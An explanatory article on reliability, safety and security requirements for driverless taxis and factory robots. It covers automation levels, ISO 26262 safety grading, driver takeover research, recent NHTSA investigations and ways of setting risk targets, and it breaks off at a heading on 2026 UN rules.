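# Reliability, safety and security requirements for highly autonomous vehicles and robots

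## Levels of autonomy, and what reliability, safety and security mean

A highly autonomous vehicle or robot moves and acts among people without continuous human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, shuttles on fixed routes, and mobile robots that carry goods through warehouses and factories. Each replaces a driver or operator who both ran the machine and noticed when something went wrong with it. Requirements for these machines cover reliability (how long the machine keeps working), safety (how much harm it may do to people) and security (how well it withstands deliberate interference). Manufacturers, regulators and fleet operators, who set or judge these requirements, use the terms more precisely than people do in everyday speech.

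A driverless taxi and a mobile factory robot illustrate the requirements. The taxi operates in ordinary traffic within a mapped part of a city. Suppose it may cause serious harm at most once in 10 million hours of driving, or 10^-7 per hour. A single taxi driving day and night would take about 1,140 years to drive that long. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would take under three years, so even this target allows a large operator a serious event every few years. The robot carries parts across a factory floor where people walk and work. It moves slowly, and the site owner decides who comes in. It can usually stop where it is without creating a new danger, which a taxi in the middle lane of a busy road often cannot do.

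### Who watches the road, and who takes over

The accepted vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels differ mainly in whether a person or the system watches the road, and which of them performs the fallback when the system can no longer drive normally.

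Both questions depend on a definition of driving. The ISO edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, divides the driving task into six subtasks: steering; speeding up and slowing down; detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task. "Watching the road" is shorthand for detecting objects and events and responding to them.

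SAE International bases its levels only on sustained performance, so it excludes automatic emergency braking, which operates only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. A car with emergency braking and no other automation is therefore Level 0, however well the braking works.

Every level except 0 and 5 has operating limits, the conditions the designers built the system for. The standards call these limits the operational design domain, or ODD. They can include road type, weather, speed, time of day and the presence of lane markings. In one example from SAE International, a vehicle operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

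A fallback is needed when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its operating limits. A person can then resume driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. An automated system performing the fallback aims for the same condition. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, this can mean stopping in the current lane, pulling off the road or returning to the depot, which carry very different risks for the passengers and the traffic behind them. The title of a 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous, and the new UN rules on automated driving use a different term, mitigated risk condition.

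| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
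| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the vehicle. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the document, used General Motors' Super Cruise to explain the difference in a 2021 interview with SAE International. Super Cruise steers and controls speed, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. It is still a Level 2 system because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to keep watching. From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task while engaged, and engineers call them an automated driving system (ADS).

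At Level 3 a person may look away from the road but must remain able to respond to a request to take over. SAE International compares this with a fire alarm, which people can notice without listening for it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. It may also be able to pull over by itself where there is a free shoulder, but it may be unable to on a bridge without one. Because this fallback works only in some places, the system is still Level 3 rather than Level 4.

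At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to respond. A Level 4 city vehicle with a serious malfunction might switch on its hazard lights, move to the side of the road, park and call for help. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its operating limits. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could. The illustrative taxi, confined to part of one city, is a Level 4 vehicle.

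People may still help a driverless vehicle from a distance, and the kind of help they give affects its level. Wendling described to SAE International a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers it around with a joystick, that person is driving remotely, and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, the person is giving remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. Either the vehicle or a remote person may therefore perform the fallback when the driver's seat is empty.

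### What a level leaves out

A level describes how driving is divided between the human and the system. SAE International states that its document imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intended the system to do, because no set of tests could establish it conclusively. A person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of taking over when asked. Similarly, putting a test driver in a Level 4 prototype does not make it Level 2.

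A higher level of automation is not always technically harder to achieve. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep people and other traffic out of their way. A Level 3 system that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. To describe a system properly, engineers have to give both its level and its operating limits, a pairing that SAE International calls a usage specification.

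The "Level 4" label is still useful for setting requirements because it means that designers cannot rely on a passenger to intervene. This bears directly on what the car-industry standard ISO 26262 calls controllability, the likelihood that the people involved can avert harm. The label does not indicate how often intervention will be needed.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because a vehicle that relies on outside communication for important functions is cooperative rather than self-sufficient, and partly because people apply the word to almost every level of driving automation. In common usage, "highly autonomous" road vehicles are roughly those at Levels 4 and 5. Robotics has no equally accepted scale, so the term doesn't correspond to particular levels for robots.

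Researchers have proposed several scales of robot autonomy. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) proposes one that runs from teleoperation, in which a person operates the robot remotely, to full autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists ten levels of robot autonomy, including shared control, decision support and supervisory control, alongside a separate scale from L0 to L5. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of development practice, covers a ten-point scale of human and computer decision-making and a six-level scale for spacecraft.

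Researchers disagree about what autonomy means as well as how many steps to divide it into. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, some treat it as a lack of human control and others as a sophisticated mental faculty, so they can explain the same result differently. For example, if people hesitate to deal with a robot, the reason could be that they have lost control over it or that its intelligence threatens them.

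Driving is one task with a fairly stable definition, but a robot may do several tasks with different degrees of autonomy. It may travel on its own, for example, while a person chooses what its arm picks up. A buyer of the factory robot therefore does better to ask the two questions about road vehicles separately for each task. For carrying parts, the answers might be that the robot watches the aisle, stops when it detects a fault, and waits for a trained worker to restart it.

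### Four properties of a system that people can trust

How well the machine must do its share of the work is a separate question, and the vocabulary for it comes largely from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) offered common definitions to two communities that had developed separately, one concerned mainly with accidental faults and the other with attackers. It uses dependability as the general term for a system's ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The attributes of dependability include reliability, availability and safety, and it overlaps with security.

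They define reliability as "continuity of correct service". Engineers who have to write a requirement usually turn this into a probability, the chance that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of completing t hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose the taxi's driving system fails on average once every 1,000 hours. Its reliability over a ten-hour shift is then e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, so roughly one shift in a hundred includes a failure.

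Availability is readiness for correct service, usually measured as the share of time the system is ready. If each of those failures takes the taxi off the road for four hours, its availability is 1,000/(1,000 + 4), or about 99.6%. A machine can have high availability but low reliability. For example, a robot that stops working for two seconds every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, but it has little chance of completing an eight-hour shift without interruption.

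Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Road-vehicle engineers use a more modest definition, the absence of unreasonable risk of harm to people, which a complete machine must meet whatever the cause of the harm. This definition rules out only unreasonable risk because some risk will remain. Avižienis and colleagues likewise acknowledge that faults are unavoidable, so no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure.

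The taxi example shows that reliability and safety can differ widely. Its driving system fails at a rate of 10^-3 per hour, while the target for serious harm is 10^-7 per hour. To meet that target, no more than one failure in 10,000 can cause serious harm, even if failures are the only source of harm. Reducing the failure rate helps, but the design must also make nearly all failures harmless.

Engineers can design a system to handle faults in two broad ways. A fail-safe system switches off or stops. A fail-operational system keeps its essential function working long enough to reach a safe state. A slow factory robot can be fail-safe in most situations. A driverless taxi needs working brakes and steering after a fault, at least until it has left traffic, so parts of it must be fail-operational.

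Security is protection against deliberate interference with a system, its data or its commands. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into three attributes. Confidentiality means nobody obtains information without authorisation, integrity means nobody alters the system without authorisation, and availability means the system remains ready for authorised actions. For a machine that moves, integrity is often the most urgent, because a false command can cause physical motion within a fraction of a second.

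### From fault to error to failure

A system can lose any of these properties through the same sequence of fault, error and failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the system's departure from correct service, an error as an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the known or presumed cause of an error.

In the taxi, the fault might be a worn connector on a radar unit. It has no effect while the car stands still. On a rough street the connector briefly loses contact, and the unit stores a distance of 60 metres to the van ahead when the true distance is 30. That value is an error. If a new measurement overwrites it before any other component uses it, the error disappears without effect. If the unit passes the value to the planning software, the radar unit has failed, and its failure acts as a fault on the planner. The planner then calculates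 a braking point that is too late, and once the taxi brakes late, the whole vehicle has failed.

Engineers can interrupt this chain in several places. A better connector prevents the fault, and a second sensor can expose the error if it does not break down for the same reason as the first. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, water in a shared cable duct could disable both sensors.

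A system can also fail with every part intact. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its job badly. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a system failure more narrowly, as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving. This definition leaves out an important group of dangers. For example, if the developers gave the taxi's camera software too few images of wheelchair users at night, the software may fail to detect one even though every component works as built. Such a case is a performance limitation.

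Attacks also fit the chain. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault, which usually needs an existing weakness inside the system, called a vulnerability, to succeed. They compare an intruder exploiting a vulnerability to a physical disturbance getting through where shielding is missing. The comparison is useful to designers because removing the internal weakness helps in both cases, but an attacker, unlike radiation, looks for that weakness.

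### Where the properties come apart

Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as properties that can conflict and force a trade-off. A taxi that never leaves its garage injures no one on the road, but it is never ready to carry a passenger. Engineers create a milder version of this problem when they tune a machine to stop at the slightest doubt. The trade-off is awkward in live traffic, because a taxi that stops too readily is unavailable to its passengers and also obstructs the cars behind it.

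Suppose an autonomous taxi turns across oncoming traffic whenever it finds a two-second gap, although the turn takes three seconds. It never breaks down, and it turns the same way every time. If its specification requires only a two-second gap, the taxi is reliable in the engineering sense but unsafe. More durable parts would not make the turn safer. The taxi needs a different rule for choosing gaps, perhaps with a run-time monitor, an independent and simpler component that checks the main system's actions and can override them.

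A third taxi has sound parts and drives well, but it accepts commands over its radio link without checking who sent them. Years of accident-free service would not reveal the weakness if nobody had tried to exploit it. An attacker who forged a stop command could halt the car on a motorway, and the same message could halt the whole fleet if every car runs the same software.

| Property | What it guards against | Usual measure | Typical design response |
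|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Wear, broken parts and defects that interrupt the function | Failures per hour; probability of completing a given period | Durable parts; backups without a common cause of failure |
| Availability | Frequent or long outages | Share of time ready for use | Fast repair, spare units, planned maintenance |
| Safety | Harm to people, whether from faults, performance limitations or foreseeable misuse | Harmful events per hour or per kilometre, by severity | A safe state after faults, operating limits, run-time monitors |
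| Security | Deliberate interference | No agreed rate; ratings of how hard an attack is and how much damage it could do | Authenticated commands, separated networks, prompt updates |

The entry for security is the weakest in the table. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure dependability and security, and measurement is hardest where there is an attacker. Engineers can estimate how quickly connectors will wear out from past connectors, but the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide because an attacker can wait for months, choose the worst moment and strike many vehicles at once. The taxi's target of 10^-7 per hour covers serious harm from any cause, but engineers can calculate with failure rates for only some of those causes.

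## Why requirements rise when people stop supervising

A dangerous error by a supervised machine can still end harmlessly if somebody notices it and acts in time. A driver brakes for a cyclist the software missed, or an operator presses the stop button. Without that person, the machine has to make fewer dangerous errors to be equally safe. The argument fits in one line:

harm rate = rate of dangerous system errors × share of errors that no person catches.

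The illustrative taxi must cause serious harm no more than 10^-7 times per hour, a target that rests on a judgement about acceptable risk. For simplicity, we assume that every uncaught dangerous error causes serious harm. If a safety driver catches 99% of dangerous errors, the driving system can make up to 10^-7 / 0.01 = 10^-5 of them per hour and still meet the target.

| Errors the supervisor catches | Errors that get through | Dangerous errors allowed per hour | Average time between errors |
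|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10^-5 | 100,000 hours |
| 90% | 10% | 10^-6 | 1 million hours |
| 50% | 50% | 2 × 10^-7 | 5 million hours |
| No supervisor | 100% | 10^-7 | 10 million hours |

Replacing a supervisor who catches 99% of errors with one who catches 90% makes the requirement ten times stricter, and removing supervision altogether makes it ten times stricter again. Most of the value of supervision therefore comes from catching the last few percent of errors. A driver who catches half the errors relaxes the requirement only by a factor of two.

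The formula counts every uncaught error as harmful, though many do no harm because the road is empty. If only one in ten did harm, every allowed rate in the table would be ten times higher, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same. The formula also ignores harm that supervisors cause, for example by grabbing the wheel when the car was behaving correctly. Its most doubtful simplification is to assume that the supervisor's performance doesn't depend on the system's, since a person may watch a good system less carefully than a poor one.

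### Controllability in ISO 26262

The car industry applies similar reasoning in ISO 26262, its standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways in which a malfunction could endanger people and rate each one on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 means more than about a tenth of its operating time.
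- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avert the harm. At C2 at least 90% could, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous protection. Below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary development practice is enough. Apart from the zero classes, the standard's table matches the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

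Suppose a fault makes a car accelerate gently in dense traffic when it should hold its speed. A collision could be fatal, so the severity is S3, and the car spends much of its time in such traffic, so the exposure is E4. Only controllability varies in the following table.

| Controllability | Example | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nearly every driver would notice and brake | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
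| C2 | Most drivers would, but some would react too late | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Nobody is in a position to brake | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

The boundaries at 99% and 90% match the supervisors in the first calculation, but the ASIL grades do not correspond to the same tenfold steps. An ASIL mainly determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function, although the higher grades also include numerical targets for hardware failures.

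The grades also move in steps. A hazard stays at C2 if the share of drivers who could avert the harm falls from 98% to 91%, but it rises to C3 if the share falls from 91% to 89%. Any further fall has no effect, so a hazard that 85% of drivers could control gets the same grade as one in a car with no driver.

Removing the driver leaves the grade unchanged for some functions. An attentive driver can do little after all four brakes fail at speed, so engineers already assign ASIL D to that hazard in ordinary cars. The grade rises for functions that the driver used to back up, such as choosing a sensible speed or noticing an object in the road. ISO 26262 also takes into account whether other people can avoid harm, for example by jumping clear, but designers of a driverless taxi can seldom count on 90% of pedestrians doing so.

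### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a supervisor's performance depends on the machine, writing mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and do the remaining tasks. An operator who only monitors gradually loses manual skill and lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, but has to take over when something unusual is happening, which demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

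The taxi's supervisor would get little practice. With a supervisor who catches 99% of dangerous errors, the taxi can make 10^-5 such errors per hour and still meet its target, so someone who supervises for one hour a day would encounter one about every 274 years. A system that made an error every 100 hours would give its supervisor regular practice, but it would cause harm 1,000 times more often than the target permits, even if the supervisor caught 99% of the errors.

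Attention also declines within a single session. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, reported an experiment on it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. About a dozen times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and participants had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each half-hour after that.

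Mackworth's percentages do not transfer to cars. Watching a road is less dull than watching a blank dial, and a driver also feels and hears what the car does, but his participants had a signal to detect every few minutes, far more often than a good driving system makes a dangerous error. Still, the experiment gives designers good reason not to assume that a willing person will catch 99% of errors after an uneventful hour.

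The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise. Its introduction warns that the better a system is, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they will supervise it, and that they may even mistake it for full automation. The regulation requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. The car must warn an inattentive driver and stop itself if the driver does not respond.

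UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". For example, a camera can confirm that a driver is facing the road but can't directly detect that they are thinking about work. The regulation also says manufacturers should avoid marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading, since a name can encourage overreliance before the driver starts the car.

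Overreliance could cancel out a software improvement. Suppose an update cuts dangerous errors from 10^-5 to 10^-6 per hour, but drivers who used to catch 99% of them relax and catch only 90%. The harm rate stays at 10^-7 per hour, even though the developer sees a tenfold improvement in its error logs. These figures are invented, and the real effect will vary with the car, the driver and the trip. But because the catch rate can change with the software, a developer cannot measure it once and reuse it for every later version.

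### The ten-second handover

A person in a Level 3 car may look away until the system signals them to take over, so nobody is watching for errors that the system does not detect. For those errors, the car has to meet almost the same requirement as a driverless one.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began. It may start sooner if the vehicle or the system has a severe failure.

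In ten seconds a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The system therefore has to recognise most problems well ahead, or be able to drive that distance after one appears. The ten-second rule gives drivers a minimum time to respond but does not guarantee they will be ready.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of warning time in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* Participants in a driving simulator did another task while the car drove itself towards an obstacle in its lane. They received a takeover request either five or seven seconds before reaching it. Those with five seconds decided and acted sooner, but they took over less well, checking the surrounding traffic less and braking more.

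*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read until the car prompted them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after monitoring and 6.1 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds.

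Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device. The average is well under ten seconds, but a designer needs to know about the slowest drivers, and the longest times that Eriksson and Stanton recorded were over ten seconds.

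Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants know they are in an experiment and probably expect a request to take over. Few have spent weeks using a system that never required them to intervene. Studies also tend to measure only the time until the driver touches the controls, although understanding the traffic can take longer. A Level 3 design must therefore keep the outcome tolerable even if the driver does not respond at all, which removes part of the expected saving over Level 4.

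### Crashes with a supervisor aboard

Two US investigations concern drivers who were supposed to be watching the whole time. On 6 May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Avride, a robotaxi developer whose cars carry passengers for Uber. The opening document, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In each crash, the automated system was driving while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

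In August Avride filed a recall covering all 223 of its systems. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could steer into an adjacent lane too close to a vehicle already there. Avride wrote that this could happen with limited warning, leaving the operator too little time to prevent a collision. The software could make such a manoeuvre "with high confidence", so the operator could not rely on the car to indicate low confidence beforehand.

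Avride's two remedies each address one factor in the supervision formula. Updates released between January and March 2026 restricted lane changes, which should reduce the number of dangerous errors. Another update, which had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, warns the operator of a possible collision, which should increase the share of errors the operator catches. In a taxi with nobody at the wheel, the warning would help only if the car acted on it.

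In a reply published by the consumer site CarComplaints in *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, Avride said that trained operators had supervised the cars, that most were moving slowly, and that other road users had triggered many of the incidents. The document that opened the investigation lists 16 crashes with one alleged minor injury, while Avride's recall report refers to 21 incidents. *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries* describes a separate inquiry into whether the company left injuries out of its crash reports.

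These crashes show that a trained person in the seat is weak protection against an error that develops faster than the person can react. Crash reports record only failed or missing interventions, so they are not enough to calculate what share of errors the operators caught. Avride's operators may have prevented many more collisions. Calculating the share would require a count of all dangerous errors, including those the operators corrected in time.

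Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla's software should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the poor visibility, alerted the driver only immediately before impact, or both. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

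On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. The analysis involves 3.2 million vehicles and can end with a recall or with no finding of a defect, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. After its own review, Tesla concluded that an updated version of the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

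NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how soon after the alert it disengages. Any delay in the first two steps leaves the driver less time to react, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres every second.

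At Level 2, the driver remains responsible and can often see fog or glare, but seeing the road does not necessarily show the driver what the cameras have missed. A driverless car has to detect its own impairment and then slow down, stop or leave the road by itself. If it fails to detect the impairment, it may not start this fallback, and there is no supervising driver who might notice the problem.

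### What else the driver contributed

Drivers correct a system's steering and braking, and they also apply rules that nobody wrote down. UNECE accepts that a Level 2 system may not comply with every country's traffic rules when it changes lanes or makes other manoeuvres, and relies on the driver to compensate. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. It argues that transferring decisions from people to the system contributes to this gap, because the system lacks a person's understanding of the context. For example, a driver needs no instruction to keep clear of a fire hose lying across the street, but the developers of a driverless taxi have to anticipate the hose or make the car respond cautiously to objects it does not recognise.

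An attentive driver may also notice the effects of an attack. If the car brakes for no visible reason or turns away from its route, the driver can override it and report what happened, even without suspecting an attacker. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi may notice the same behaviour but has no controls. When the taxi is empty, nobody is there to notice, so the vehicle and its remote operators need their own ways to detect and respond to interference.

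Unattended machines also tend to run for longer between human checks. The taxi's driving system, which fails on average once per 1,000 hours, has about a 15% chance of failing during a week of continuous operation, against 1% in a ten-hour shift. The longer run also gives a small undetected fault more time to combine with a second one. A driver may notice a new vibration or a smell of hot brakes during the first minutes of a shift, and an unattended machine has to perform these checks that the driver made without thinking.

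Software errors add a risk that individual human drivers do not pose in the same form, because every taxi that shares the software can make the same error in the same situation. In May 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 miles per hour. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) reported that the car was unoccupied. Waymo first thought it could fix the software without interrupting service, but suspended operations in six cities after videos showed two more of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

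A shared error doesn't necessarily raise the average rate of harm per hour, but it concentrates the harm. Suppose the software in a fleet of 1,000 taxis handles standing water badly. Nothing happens for months, and then dozens of cars encounter flooded roads during a storm one afternoon. Most attentive drivers would probably stop at the water's edge, and some would warn others. Shared software has the advantage that one correction can reach every car, but until it does, the operator needs a way to restrict or stop the whole fleet.

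### Speed, weight and surroundings also matter

A fully autonomous machine does not always need stricter requirements than a supervised one. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, include a category of low autonomy in which a machine performs a simple task with nobody ready to take over. One of their examples is a kitchen blender that switches itself off when its blades hit something hard. They treat safety-critical actions, whose failure could cause death or serious damage, separately from the level of autonomy.

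A factory robot with a total mass of 300 kilograms, moving at 1.5 metres per second, has a kinetic energy of about 340 joules. An 1,800-kilogram car on a motorway at 120 km/h has about a million joules, roughly 3,000 times as much. The robot can stop within a metre or two, while the car needs more than 90 metres even with firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. Kinetic energy explains much of the difference in how severe an accident can be, though a slow robot can still crush someone against a wall.

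ISO 26262 applies only to road vehicles, but its scales make the comparison with the robot clearer. If an impact with the robot would cause only light or moderate injuries (S1), people are often nearby (E4) and nobody supervises it (C3), the total is 8, which would mean ASIL B. A dangerous fault in a supervised car on the motorway might rate S3, E4 and C2, which total 9, or ASIL C. The unsupervised robot would therefore have the lower requirement. If the site owner limited people's presence in the aisle to a small part of the robot's working time (E2), the robot's rating would fall to QM.

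On the same scales, the robot in the busy aisle would rate S1, E4 and C1, which gives QM, if a worker could almost always stop it in time. Without that worker, the rating rises to B. Autonomy therefore raises requirements when the same machine does the same job in the same place without a competent supervisor. A more automated machine does not necessarily have stricter requirements than a different, less automated one.

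Designers can compensate for the lack of a supervisor by simplifying the environment or the task. Burton and McDermid point out that fully autonomous systems already operate on railways and in factories, where the environment is relatively controlled. Fisher and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a system does and how independently it can do it, so a narrower task can permit more autonomy. A developer of driverless taxis might therefore begin on slow streets in dry weather.

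Removing people can even reduce the potential harm. A delivery vehicle with no one inside has no occupants to injure, although it can still hit a pedestrian. Such advantages last only while the conditions that create them hold. The factory robot loses much of its advantage if its owner doubles its speed, loads it with projecting steel bars or lets visitors walk through the aisle.

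## Setting the risk target and the operating limits

Before engineers can choose sensors or backup brakes for the taxi, somebody has to decide how much harm it may cause, who may suffer it, and in which conditions the taxi will drive. These decisions depend on one another. A target the taxi cannot meet in snow may be easy to meet on dry streets at 30 km/h, and a taxi that meets its target on average can still be unusually dangerous for cyclists. The figure of 10^-7 per hour also needs a justification. Laws and standards offer three criteria, which can lead to different conclusions about the same car.

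### Three yardsticks

The broadest criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, the road-vehicle definition of safety. The developer must be able to justify whatever risk remains. If the taxi misjudges one kind of junction and an update would correct the error, the developer can't justify that risk by pointing to good results elsewhere. The criterion adapts easily to new technology, but nobody can apply it without first deciding which risks are unreasonable.

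Safety relative to the average human driver is easier to measure. In 2017 a German government ethics commission recommended licensing automated systems only if they were expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. The argument for this standard is that if the present machine is already safer than the people it would replace, more people will die while regulators wait for a better one. But the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or speeding. About three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver. Drunk drivers probably cover only a small share of the miles, so the death rate for everyone else is likely to be well over 20% below the average. An automated taxi with a death rate 10% below the average would then be more dangerous than a sober driver, and a passenger who switched to it from an ordinary taxi would be at greater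 risk.

The standard of a competent and careful driver excludes drunk and exhausted drivers from the comparison. Engineers can apply it to one situation at a time by asking whether such a driver would have avoided a particular crash. But even a careful driver has occasional lapses, so the developer must decide whether the taxi should match that driver's normal behaviour or overall record. The standard may also be too low, because radar can detect a vehicle through fog that a human could not see through, and a taxi that only matched a careful driver would not make use of that advantage.

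| Case | No unreasonable risk | Fewer injuries than the average driver | Competent and careful driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out too close for anyone to stop, and the taxi's speed was sensible | Permitted | Permitted, but the injury counts towards the total | Permitted |
| The taxi handles one kind of junction badly but injures fewer people overall | Forbidden if the developer could reasonably correct it | Permitted | Forbidden |
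| The taxi is slightly safer than the average driver but worse than a sober, rested one | Open to judgement | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Total injuries fall, but more pedestrians are hurt | Depends on how the rule adds up risk | Permitted | Forbidden if a careful driver would have avoided the extra injuries |

### When total harm falls but one group suffers more

Suppose human drivers in the taxi's part of the city seriously injure 100 people a year, 70 in vehicles and 30 on foot. If driverless taxis replaced those drivers and seriously injured 35 people in vehicles and 45 on foot each year, the total would fall to 80. That is a strong argument for the taxis, but the risk to pedestrians would rise by half, and they would get little of the benefit.

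The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with manual driving in similar services and situations. On its face, this wording allows fewer injuries inside vehicles to offset more injuries outside them. The regulation also forbids a system to put occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle, or to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Because these rules concern the system's response in critical situations, they may not cover a taxi that does not favour its passengers but detects pedestrians less well.

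A regulator could set a separate ceiling for each group, in this case 70 injuries in vehicles and 30 on foot. The developer would then have to improve pedestrian detection before launch or keep the taxis away from the busiest shopping streets. During any delay, though, people in vehicles would suffer 35 injuries a year that the taxis would have prevented. Separate ceilings still seem fairer when the groups are large, because pedestrians did not choose the new risk. For small groups, injury counts are too low to enforce a ceiling. If serious injuries to wheelchair users happen only once every few years, a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for a decade, so the developer has to test directly how well the taxis detect wheelchair users.

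### The UN rules of June 2026

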